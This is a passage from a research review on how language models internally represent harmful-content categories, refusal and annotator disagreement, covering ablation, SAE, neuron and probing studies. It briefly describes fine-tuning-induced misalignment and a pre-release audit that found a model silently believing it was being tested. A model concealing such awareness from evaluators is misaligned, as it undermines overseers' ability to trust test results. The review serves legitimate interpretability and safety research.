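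Refusal is also separable, since the researchers could impair it without impairing the model's ability to produce harmful responses, or vice versa. Refusal depends mainly on a few consecutive layers, while the parameters for harmful responses are spread more widely. Recognition of harmful content is harder to isolate, at least in Llama, where attempts to remove it also damaged factual knowledge and coherence.

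Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Removing the parameters for harmful responses before this training didn't reduce the effect, but removing a different small set did. Answering a harmful request and giving bad answers to innocent questions therefore seem to depend on different parameters, even when both answers would fall under financial advice in a taxonomy.

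Orgad and colleagues say that the parameters they found are necessary for harmful responses but not sufficient. A model with only these parameters doesn't work at all, because writing a phishing email also takes grammar and general knowledge. Much of the specific knowledge also remains after these parameters are removed, since further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses. The researchers don't think the method is ready to use as a defence, partly because they haven't tested it on larger models.

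### How safety training changes the arrangement

Companies train chat models to refuse content that a policy prohibits. If that training makes harmful responses depend on a few shared parameters, malware and hate speech share those parameters because developers trained the model to treat them alike, not because it learned independently that they have something in common.

Orgad and colleagues favour part of this explanation. Without losing more than five points of trivia accuracy, they could reduce harmful responses by at most 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B before chat and safety training, compared with 92.2% in the finished chat model. They also followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. The next table shows those results, with a loss of up to ten points of trivia accuracy permitted.

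| Stage of training | Reduction in harmful responses | Reduction with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of text prediction | 47% | – |
| After training on long texts | 78% | – |
| After training on example conversations | 82% | 39% |
| After training on preferred answers | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After the training on example conversations, most of the reduction came from extra refusals. The researchers could impair the harmful responses themselves only after the model had learned to prefer some answers over others. Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no explicit safety training, support the same explanation, since the reduction was only 40% with refusals disabled.

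Other results fit this pattern less well. The Qwen models were highly separable even before chat training. Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' original training text already contained refusals, because these models often refused harmful requests. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work that found substantial refusal in other models before chat training and concluded that later training amplifies an existing mechanism. Model size also matters, since harmful responses weren't separable in a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters but were in those with 14 and 32 billion. Each stage of OLMo's training changed many things besides safety, so the researchers say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause.

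The OLMo measurements at each stage also don't fully support the claim about a shared mechanism. They show that harmful responses became easier to separate from general ability, but not that malware and hate speech came to share more parameters with each other. That overlap may have existed from the start. The clearest evidence on how categories relate to each other during training comes from Pace and colleagues, who found that the directions for different harms in this model never merged into one. But those directions came from prompts, so they are evidence about recognition and perhaps refusal, not production.

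There is therefore fairly good evidence that safety training makes the production of harmful content more separable, but only weak evidence that it creates what the categories have in common. Researchers could test the second claim by training two copies of a model to refuse different lists of content, the first including tailored financial advice and the second omitting it. If removing the parameters found from malware responses made only the first copy reluctant to discuss pensions, then training on that list would have caused the model to group financial advice with malware.

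## Whether single internal features match policy categories

A successful linear probe for hate speech shows that the annotators' labels can be read from a model's activations, but the researcher chose the category. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels. An SAE feature that was active on text that meets a policy's definition of hate speech, and on almost nothing else, would be better evidence that the category is a real division in the model's activations.

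Researchers use labels afterwards, to look for the feature that best fits a category. This search can produce matches by luck. If each of 65,536 features were active on a random half of all texts, on average one of them would perfectly match the labels of any 16 texts. Researchers therefore have to choose features using one set of texts and test them on another.

### Comparing features with categories

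Researchers first run labelled texts through the model and the SAE and record which features fire on each text. An SAE gives every feature a value at every token, and researchers commonly count a feature as firing on a text if its value is above zero at any token. They then calculate precision and recall for each pair of feature and category. Precision is the share of the texts the feature fires on that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category's texts that the feature fires on. A feature that matched a category would have precision and recall close to 100%.

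In this invented example, a feature fires on half of the hate speech and a third of the harassment, 110 texts in all.

| Texts | Number | Feature fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 120 | 60 | 55% | 50% |
| Harassment | 120 | 40 | 36% | 33% |
| Both together | 240 | 100 | 91% | 42% |
| Harmless | 360 | 10 | – | – |

The feature matches neither the hate category nor the harassment category, because it activates on texts from both. It is precise for the two combined, so it probably responds to something that abusive texts share, such as insults about a person's body. The researcher would have to read the 110 texts to find out.

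Precision also depends on the mix of texts. With 1,200 harassing texts instead of 120, the same feature would fire on 400 of them, and its precision for hate speech would fall from 55% to 13%, while its recall would stay at 50%.

Several features may match a category better than one does. Suppose a second feature fires on the other 60 hateful texts and on nothing else. If a text counts as hateful when either feature fires, recall is 100% and precision is 71%. But a researcher who combines hundreds of weighted features is training a probe again, so the result should include the number of features needed.

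Knowing which inputs activate a feature isn't enough to tell what it means. Some features fire on nearly everything in a harm dataset, like the refusal features that Joad and colleagues found for all 11 of their prompt sets. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found that harm-category labels inferred from features' activations matched the majority label of three annotators 13.42% of the time.

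*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for claims about what features represent. A name based on a few texts that activate a feature is weak evidence of its meaning. The evidence is stronger if the name predicts whether new texts will activate the feature, and stronger still if those texts include near misses, such as a post that quotes a slur to condemn it.

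### A toxicity classifier made of a few features

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, carried out the matching procedure for a single category, toxic text. The team develops the open Qwen models and trained SAEs for seven of them. It took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half toxic and half clean, and used 4,000 to find features and 1,000 to test them. Each feature f got the score

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

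The researchers took the one, two, five or ten highest-scoring features in a layer and labeled a text toxic if any of them fired on any token. They did not train a classifier on these features.

In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.67 for labelling every text toxic. A rule that catches 90% of the toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones would have an F1 of 0.90. Adding more features helped little, and using a tenth of the labelled data kept about 99% of the performance. The reported scores are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen by its score on the test texts, but choosing the layer by Δ beforehand worked nearly as well.

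These models contain a few features, learned without labels, that come close to matching what annotators called toxic. The SAEs use activations from models that haven't had chat training, so refusal training can't have created these features.

The researchers then applied the English features, unchanged, to the other languages. The features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The larger model did better. When the researchers searched for features separately in each language, the features they found overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. The English features respond to more than English spelling, since a list of English swear words would flag almost nothing in Russian. They could still be features for swearing, because a multilingual model may represent a swear word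 and its translation in much the same way. A company that used them to enforce one rule worldwide would enforce it less accurately in Amharic than in English.

The labels were only "toxic" and "clean", so the test can't show whether any feature separates hate from harassment, or a threat from an insult. The classification rule is also badly suited to a policy with exemptions. If a post quotes a slur and then condemns it, the feature may fire at the slur, and nothing later in the post can cancel that.

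*Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare these features with an ordinary probe or with a classifier that only counts words. This matters because Lamsiyah and colleagues found that studies disagree about whether SAE features beat probes, and that the choice of baseline affects the answer. Some results favouring SAE features came from comparing them with a probe on the last token alone. In another study, their advantage shrank when the probe could also use the whole text. A rule that uses every token should therefore be compared with a probe that does too.

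The Qwen researchers also looked for features that no category in the training data covered. They used language models to describe the features in one layer of Qwen3-8B and pick out those relevant to safety, then checked which of these never fired on a sample from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset. They then generated examples that activated 99.74% of the target features. That figure is high partly because they kept only examples that activated the intended feature. The effect on behaviour is more convincing, since training on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones came close to the safety results of training on 120,000 ordinary ones. A dataset organised by people's categories had apparently left out distinctions useful for safety that the model already represented.

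### Training features to follow a taxonomy

If ordinary SAE features don't match a taxonomy, researchers can train features that do. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) stacked three SAEs, one for each level of a taxonomy. In their animal taxonomy, the first SAE has a reserved feature, or slot, for each of 18 animals, such as the cow. The second has a slot for each of six classes, such as mammals, and the third has slots for two broad groups, such as vertebrates. The researchers labeled each training question only with its animal. To get the class label, they added up the probabilities that the first SAE gave to the animals in each class, so a question that activates "cow" also trains the "mammal" slot. A second taxonomy covers facts about people, such as employers and places of birth.

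To measure how widely a concept is spread, Guo and colleagues calculated each feature's share ρ of the total activation on questions about the concept. The effective number of features is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \rho_j \ln \rho_j\Big)$$

N is 1 if a single feature has all the activation and 4 if four features share it equally. These are the averages for the animal taxonomy:

| Level | N, ordinary SAE | N, TaxoSAE | Strongest feature's share, ordinary SAE | Strongest feature's share, TaxoSAE |
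|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 645 | 4.7 | 1.5% | 64% |
| Classes | 416 | 1.7 | 1.3% | 89% |
| Broad groups | 347 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 100% |

The figure of 645 counts every feature active on questions about cows, presumably including features for question marks and lifespans, so it doesn't mean that an ordinary SAE splits "cow" into 645 pieces. When the researchers picked the most distinctive ordinary feature for each animal, those features identified the right animal 61% of the time, compared with 84% for TaxoSAE's slots.

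TaxoSAE also did well on a version of the tougher test of concepts, which is whether one can be removed without damaging anything else. Suppressing the slot for a concept reduced accuracy on questions about that concept to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other questions stayed between 91% and 100%. By comparison, suppressing the best ordinary feature for a class of animals reduced accuracy on questions about other classes to 43%.

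These gains show that an SAE can concentrate a concept in one place if it gets the right labels, but not that the language model itself keeps the concept in one place. When Guo and colleagues left out the part of the training that ties slots to the taxonomy, performance fell to about the level of features assigned at random. TaxoSAE therefore resembles a probe, since it finds the categories that the researcher names. A company could probably train a slot for its own hate speech category wherever a probe could detect that category, but the slot would reflect the model's own concepts no better than the probe would. The gains also mean that if an ordinary SAE's features match a category poorly, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the category.

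The results on new animals reveal more about the model. The researchers tested 24 animals that had no slot, and the second SAE chose the right class 64% of the time, compared with 26% for the best ordinary features. Nobody had given the SAE the information that a beetle is an insect, so that information came from the language model. One could test a policy category the same way, by training a "hate" slot on antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts and a "harassment" slot on personal abuse, then checking which one activates on posts that mock disabled people.

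There are reasons to expect worse results for a policy. Whether a slur is hate speech depends on who uses it and why, while a cow is a mammal in every sentence. Policy categories also overlap, whereas each concept in these taxonomies has at most one parent. The main language model was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers had trained it on the facts and on links such as the one between cows and mammals shortly before they looked for that taxonomy inside it. They got similar results for the facts about people with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is also small.

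### How the size of the dictionary changes the answer

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE, often called its dictionary size. With a small dictionary, one feature may cover abusive language in general. That feature would have high recall but low precision for hate speech, and a researcher would conclude that the model's concept is broader than the policy's. In a larger dictionary trained on the same model, the feature can split into narrower ones, for example for slurs against Jews or for insults about weight. The slur feature would have high precision but low recall for hate speech, which would lead a researcher to conclude that the model's concepts are narrower than the policy's.

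In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) measured an effect of this splitting. They found features related to profanity and derogatory language in Gemma-2-2B, using one SAE with about 16,000 features and another with about 65,000, and steered the model away from those features. Steering with the best single feature from the larger SAE left the model's text more toxic than steering with the broader feature from the smaller SAE, by an average of 0.062 on a toxicity detector's score. The difference shrank to 0.01 when they added up the vectors of all the toxic features they had identified in the larger SAE.

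This study used only English and a narrow definition of toxicity, but it suggests a sensible way to report results. Researchers could give the best precision and recall for one, five and fifty features at several dictionary sizes, instead of asking whether some feature matches a category. A match that appears at only one size may reflect the SAE more than the model.

### Neurons as the unit

One way to avoid choosing a dictionary size is to use the model's own neurons. Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons, and each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the activation. Many researchers gave up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. In one image model, for instance, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

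Several studies in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

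Cammarata warns against treating these numbers as exact, because they depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This uncertainty matters for policy categories because, if a neuron responds strongly to racial slurs and weakly to rudeness, how well it matches hate speech depends on the cut-off.

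The number of neurons that match a policy category may also depend on the size of the model. In Cammarata's image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. If language models behave similarly, a small one might have a single neuron for abuse in general, and a large one might have several, each for a particular kind of abuse.

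In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, and tested 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token to keep predictions almost unchanged fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore have cleaner neurons and still spread a category over more of them.

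Other researchers doubt the broader claim. According to a newsroomamerica.com report (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the activation as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about password cracking and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The link is the name "John", which the neuron adds in both cases, for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

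If the labelled texts included several requests about John the Ripper, this neuron would fire on them, and the matching procedure would wrongly count it as covering part of a "hacking" category, although its function is unrelated to harm. Researchers who match units to categories should therefore also check how each unit affects the output.

Some neurons do track harmful content. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by their descriptions, the texts that activate them and what they add to the output, without training on labelled examples. These neurons mostly beat searches for keywords or similar passages at spotting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labels usually did better still. The labels evidently supplied information that the chosen neurons lacked, which could be where annotators draw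 the line between harmful and harmless text, or quirks of the dataset like those that mislead probes. Testing on unfamiliar datasets would help to tell which.

### Evidence from the strongest models

No published study seems to have measured how well single features match policy categories in one of the strongest closed models. The largest model in the Qwen toxicity test had 8 billion parameters. Cammarata reports similar findings about neurons in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but those findings concern how clean neurons are in general, not whether they match categories of harm.

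In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) took a different approach, training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The audit examined this kind of behaviour and didn't compare the descriptions with a content policy.

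Researchers could run the same procedure on hateful posts and count how often the descriptions mention hate speech. They would be analysing sentences instead of features, so they wouldn't have to choose a dictionary size. But a copy of the model would write the descriptions, and it might use "hate speech" in the ordinary sense instead of the policy's. Researchers would still have to compare the descriptions with posts labelled under the policy, especially posts that its exemptions allow.

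## Whether models are uncertain where annotators disagree

If a model's concept of hate speech has the same boundary as people's, posts that divide annotators should be borderline for the model too. The model should give them a probability of being hate speech near 0.5, or a probe's score for them should fall near its threshold. Testing this requires a measure of how much annotators disagree about each post.

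A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the rater fraction, which is the share of annotators who put a post in the category. He and colleagues used the same formula to score ambiguous rules. Entropy is 1 bit when the fraction is 0.5, 0.88 when it is 0.3, 0.47 when it is 0.1, and 0 when everyone agrees. A fraction of 0.7 also gives 0.88, so entropy doesn't show whether most annotators put the post in the category.

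The entropy of annotators' labels is unreliable when there are few annotators. Suppose 30% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful. Five annotators picked at random would still be unanimous 17% of the time, and the post would then have an entropy of 0. This noise makes a model's uncertainty look less closely related to human disagreement than it is.

### Models split on the same texts as people

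In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contains negative campaigning. For each task, the three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts using the same written instructions. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement among the researchers varied from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric.

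The researchers set aside one person's labels and called a text clear if the other two people agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't. They then measured how often the models matched the labels they had set aside, and repeated this for each of the three people. They also measured disagreement between models as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models that put the text in the category. This is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

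| Tasks | Match with left-out person, clear texts | Match, ambiguous texts | Disagreement between models, people unanimous | Disagreement between models, people split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable (human alpha above 0.4) | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Less reliable | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed with people, and with each other, mostly on texts that also divided people. But they disagreed with each other less than the people did. Two dissenters among 13 models give a disagreement score of 0.26, while a 2–1 split among three people gives 0.44. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because these texts were chosen because people disagreed on them.

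Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to ambiguity in the texts and the instructions. When they clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the human annotators (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the annotators reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two older models with 7 billion parameters did worse with the longer instructions.

None of the 14 tasks is about harmful content, and three doctoral students in political science probably differ less in their values than the public does. The study is therefore good evidence that people and models find the same texts hard to classify under a shared rule, but it provides little evidence about disputes over what should count as hateful.

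### Confidence in a single answer

Yadav's audit used Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments from news sites. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that raters saw each comment without the one it replied to and labelled it "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The dataset records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, ran 142,658 of these comments, with extra ones on which annotators were divided, through an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav asked the model ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic, six covered particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats, insults and attacks on identity, and three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

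Yadav measured the model's uncertainty about the main question by how close its probability was to 0.5. This uncertainty had almost no correlation with human disagreement (Spearman −0.04). Yadav then tested how well this and other signals could identify the most contested quarter of comments.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the main question | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty of a word-counting classifier trained on these comments | 0.70 |
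| Spread over the six kinds of toxicity | 0.75 |
| Spread over sarcasm, coded language and personal targets | 0.52 |

"Spread" here means the average entropy of the model's answers, so it is high when several of them are close to 0.5. For example, the model might give a probability near 1 that a comment is toxic, but probabilities near 0.5 that it is an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity.

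A misplaced boundary may explain much of the model's failure to be uncertain where annotators disagree. In an ordinary sample of comments, when the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, only 49% of raters on average had called the comment toxic. It gave 96% to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. After Yadav recalibrated the probabilities, an original 50% corresponded to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic. Like a strict annotator, the model places many of the comments that divide people well past its boundary for toxicity. Measuring its uncertainty from a corrected midpoint would test this explanation.

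The spread may succeed merely because it separates harmless comments from mildly toxic ones. A harmless comment gets six answers near 0, so its spread is low, and almost any sign of toxicity raises it. If raters disagree about most of the comments that any of them call toxic, this separation alone will make the spread seem to detect disagreement.

The result also didn't carry over to a hate speech dataset of 7,599 comments, where the spread had an AUROC of only 0.52. Yadav suggests that the six questions no longer matched what people disagreed about. On 435 Civil Comments, the spread was only slightly better than the model's ordinary uncertainty, at 0.61 compared with 0.56.

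Specialist toxicity classifiers didn't need the extra questions. On the same 435 comments, the AUROC was 0.75 for the uncertainty of Google's Perspective and 0.77 for that of one version of Detoxify, an open classifier. Both were trained on Civil Comments. A version of Detoxify trained on Wikipedia comments reached 0.65, so part of the specialists' advantage probably comes from training on these raters' labels.

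A company might not want to send the most contested comments to human reviewers. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a review costs 0.5. Yadav treats the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If that probability is 1/2, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, so a review saves nothing. If the probability is 1/6, removing the comment and leaving it up both have an expected cost of about 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. With these costs, the model's ordinary uncertainty was better than the spread at choosing comments for review, mostly because its misplaced midpoint of 0.24 happened to be close to 1/6.

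### Confident models with different boundaries

Models can disagree with each other about the same texts that people disagree about, even if no single model is uncertain. For example, 13 models could rank comments by severity in the same order but have different cut-offs for "toxic". Each model would be certain about every comment except those at its own cut-off. The models would still disagree about comments between the lowest and highest cut-offs, and people may disagree about those comments too.

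In that case, Nakamura and colleagues would find that models disagree with one another where people do, while Yadav would find that a single model's confidence does little to predict whether people disagree. Nakamura's tasks also used detailed instructions and mostly clear texts, whereas Yadav deliberately included many contested comments.

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct support for this explanation. The researchers asked 12 language models whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. Five trained annotators had labelled every tweet. When the researchers repeated the question with different amounts of randomness, each model mostly gave the same answer, with a kappa above 0.75 even on tweets that had split the annotators 3–2. But the models often disagreed with each other about those tweets.

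The models' accuracy also fell sharply as annotators agreed less. Individual annotators' accuracy would fall nearly as much, although Lu, Ma and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models struggle with ambiguous cases. The table compares GPT-4o, the most accurate model tested, with an annotator picked at random from the five.

| How the annotators split | GPT-4o matches the majority | One of the five matches the majority |
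|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 94% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 81% | 80% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 60% |

The last column follows from the definition of a majority. A new annotator would probably match the majority slightly less often, because their vote wouldn't have counted towards it. The same caution applies to Muhumuza and colleagues' finding that two classifiers were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed HateXplain posts than on agreed ones. When three annotators split 2–1, they match the majority only 67% of the time on average.

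The models in Lu, Ma and colleagues' study also tended to be strict. When three of five annotators called a tweet inoffensive, the models did so too only 46% of the time. This fits the misplaced boundary in Yadav's audit.

Models' uncertainty is also only weakly linked to human disagreement on tasks other than judging toxic language. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) tested 13 models on judging whether one statement follows from another, and the median correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.235. When the models judged statements about images, it was 0.147. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that image classifiers nearly always agreed on the pictures they were most confident about, but people still disagreed about some of them.

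### Predicting disagreement instead of showing it

A model that answers confidently may still have information about how much annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a post hateful. A model asked for the majority's verdict could correctly answer "hateful" with complete confidence and also be able to predict that 40% would disagree. Researchers can test for this by asking the model what percentage of annotators would call the post hateful.

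In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a model to estimate the fraction of raters who would choose a label. They tested models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on five datasets covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot answers. After giving a model the annotation guidelines, they either asked it for the fraction directly or asked ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. On a random sample of items, predictions from asking directly correlated better with human disagreement in 95% of 120 comparisons. A model can therefore have information about disagreement that doesn't show in its ordinary answers.

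They also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built on the same base models. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. On the items that divided annotators most, the reasoning models predicted the rater fraction more accurately than the chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Ordinary chat models usually did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, so writing out reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause of the reasoning models' weaker results.

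The effect was smaller for hate speech than this suggests. On the most contested posts, the predicted fraction was off by an average of 0.233 for chat models that answered immediately, 0.207 for those that reasoned first, and 0.222 for the reasoning models. All three did worse than always predicting 0.5, which would have been off by at most 0.167 because the rater fraction for each of these posts was between 1/3 and 2/3. The models weren't told that they were seeing only contested posts, and any model that predicts close to 0.5 scores well on this test.

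Ni and colleagues read 40 answers to see why the reasoning models did worse. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models' answers focused on the guidelines and treated them as something everyone would apply the same way, while the chat models' answers covered how people from different backgrounds might react. Focusing on the guidelines is a weakness when predicting survey opinions, but it may be an advantage when a company wants every post judged by one written rule.

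Small models trained on thousands of human labels were often better than much larger language models at predicting where annotators disagree. On a random sample of hate speech posts, one small model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with human disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also found that language models struggled to reproduce the split among annotators when asked to consider several perspectives on offensive tweets.

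### Training a model to state the split

Researchers have also trained language models to express the right amount of doubt about such cases. Lu, Ma and colleagues reported in 2025 that including contested tweets in training improved accuracy and alignment with human judgement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. In the first stage, the models learned to copy example answers. Texts on which annotators agreed counted more towards learning the label, and contested texts more towards learning to explain why people might disagree.

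The second stage rewarded the models for good explanations and for confidence that matched the annotators' split. If 60% of annotators call a tweet offensive, a model that labels it offensive with 0.95 confidence is off by 0.35 and gets a calibration reward of 0.65. With 0.6 confidence, it gets the full reward of 1.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on offensive tweets from the dataset that Lu, Ma and colleagues used. The correlations are with the share of annotators who chose each label.

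| Training | Accuracy | Average error in the split | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Majority labels only | 82% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 80% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Full method | 84% | 0.16 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement in average error came from simply training on human labels, and the full method added a little more. These correlations aren't comparable with the one in Yadav's audit because they also rise when a model chooses the right label more often, whereas Yadav's measured only how uncertain the model was.

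The skill transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on sarcasm with the full method, Qwen had a smaller average error on offensive tweets than the untrained model, but a lower correlation (0.53 compared with 0.58). Training on sentiment raised the correlation slightly, to 0.60. So the model may have learned partly to be less confident in general, and partly what people disagree about in the task it was trained on.

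### What activations have shown so far

All these results concern models' outputs, which may not reflect what their activations contain. A chat model might represent a post as borderline and still answer with near certainty because its training favoured decisive answers. No published study seems to have tested whether the posts that divide annotators lie near a policy category's boundary in a model's activations, though a few have tested related questions.

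The closest study is *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026). They used 421 four-option general-knowledge questions that older adults had answered, and measured how evenly people's answers were divided by calculating their entropy. At every layer, they trained a linear regression to predict this entropy from the activation at the last token. The activations carried a stronger signal of human uncertainty than the models' output probabilities did. They also compared 15 open models before and after training to follow instructions, and found that this training made output uncertainty less like people's.

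This makes it plausible that models represent more about disagreement than their outputs show. But people disagree on general-knowledge questions largely because some of them don't know the answer. An annotator who objects to a reclaimed slur may know everything relevant about the word and still disagree with another annotator.

Work on ambiguous language has a similar limitation, because people can agree on what an insult means and still disagree about whether it is hate speech. A question like "Where is the bank?" is also ambiguous without being controversial. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, subtracted activations for clear sentences from those for ambiguous versions. Steering with the resulting directions weakly changed models' judgements of whether a sentence was ambiguous, with a larger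 effect on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small number of neurons are enough to detect ambiguous questions.

Moral conflict is perhaps a better comparison. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on small open models to detect moral dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for two values, such as care and authority, only partly accounted for the direction for dilemmas between them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent moral tension itself. However, the probes only had to separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so the unexplained part of a dilemma direction could come from the dilemmas' subjects or style. Reblitz-Richardson also did not measure whether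 people disagreed about the dilemmas.

Lu, Ji and colleagues compared activations with annotators' disagreement about sarcasm. They mapped Qwen's activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar points together. After the full training, texts with high agreement were mostly inside the sarcastic and ordinary clusters, while contested texts were more often near the edges. This is suggestive, but t-SNE can distort distances, and they didn't measure the pattern. They had trained the model on annotators' disagreement, so the map isn't evidence about models without that training.

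### A test of the boundary in activations

A direct test would start with posts that many people have labelled. Researchers would train a probe for hate speech using only clear cases, such as posts that fewer than 10% or more than 90% of raters called hate speech. They would exclude contested posts from training because the majority labels would teach the probe to score those posts as clearly hateful or clearly not. They would then apply the probe to new posts, including contested ones.

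If the probe has weights w and a constant b, the distance of post i from its boundary is

$$d_i = \frac{|w \cdot a_i + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where a_i is the activation for the post. The researchers would then fit a regression that predicts the entropy of the rater fraction, H_i, from this distance:

$$H_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d_i + \beta_2 u_i + \beta_3 \ell_i + \gamma_{t(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

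Here u_i is the uncertainty of a word-counting classifier trained on the same clear posts, ℓ_i is the post's length, γ is a separate constant for each topic t, and ε_i is the remaining error. If contested posts are borderline for the model, β₁ should be negative, because disagreement should fall as distance grows. The control for wording is essential because, in Yadav's audit, a word-counting classifier picked out contested comments with an AUROC of 0.70. The test also requires the usual probe controls, such as unfamiliar datasets and an untrained model.

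A negative β₁ that survives these controls would be good evidence that the model's boundary is close to the annotators' boundary. It wouldn't show that the model uses its boundary when it refuses a request. If β₁ is negative without the controls but near zero with them, the probe's distance only reflects things like alarming words or unusual topics, which also divide people.

A value near zero would need more careful interpretation, because the model's boundary could just be in a different place from the annotators'. In this invented example, each column is a probe score, the probe's threshold is 0, and each cell shows the entropy of posts with that score.

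| | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same boundary as annotators | 0.14 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Stricter boundary than annotators | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

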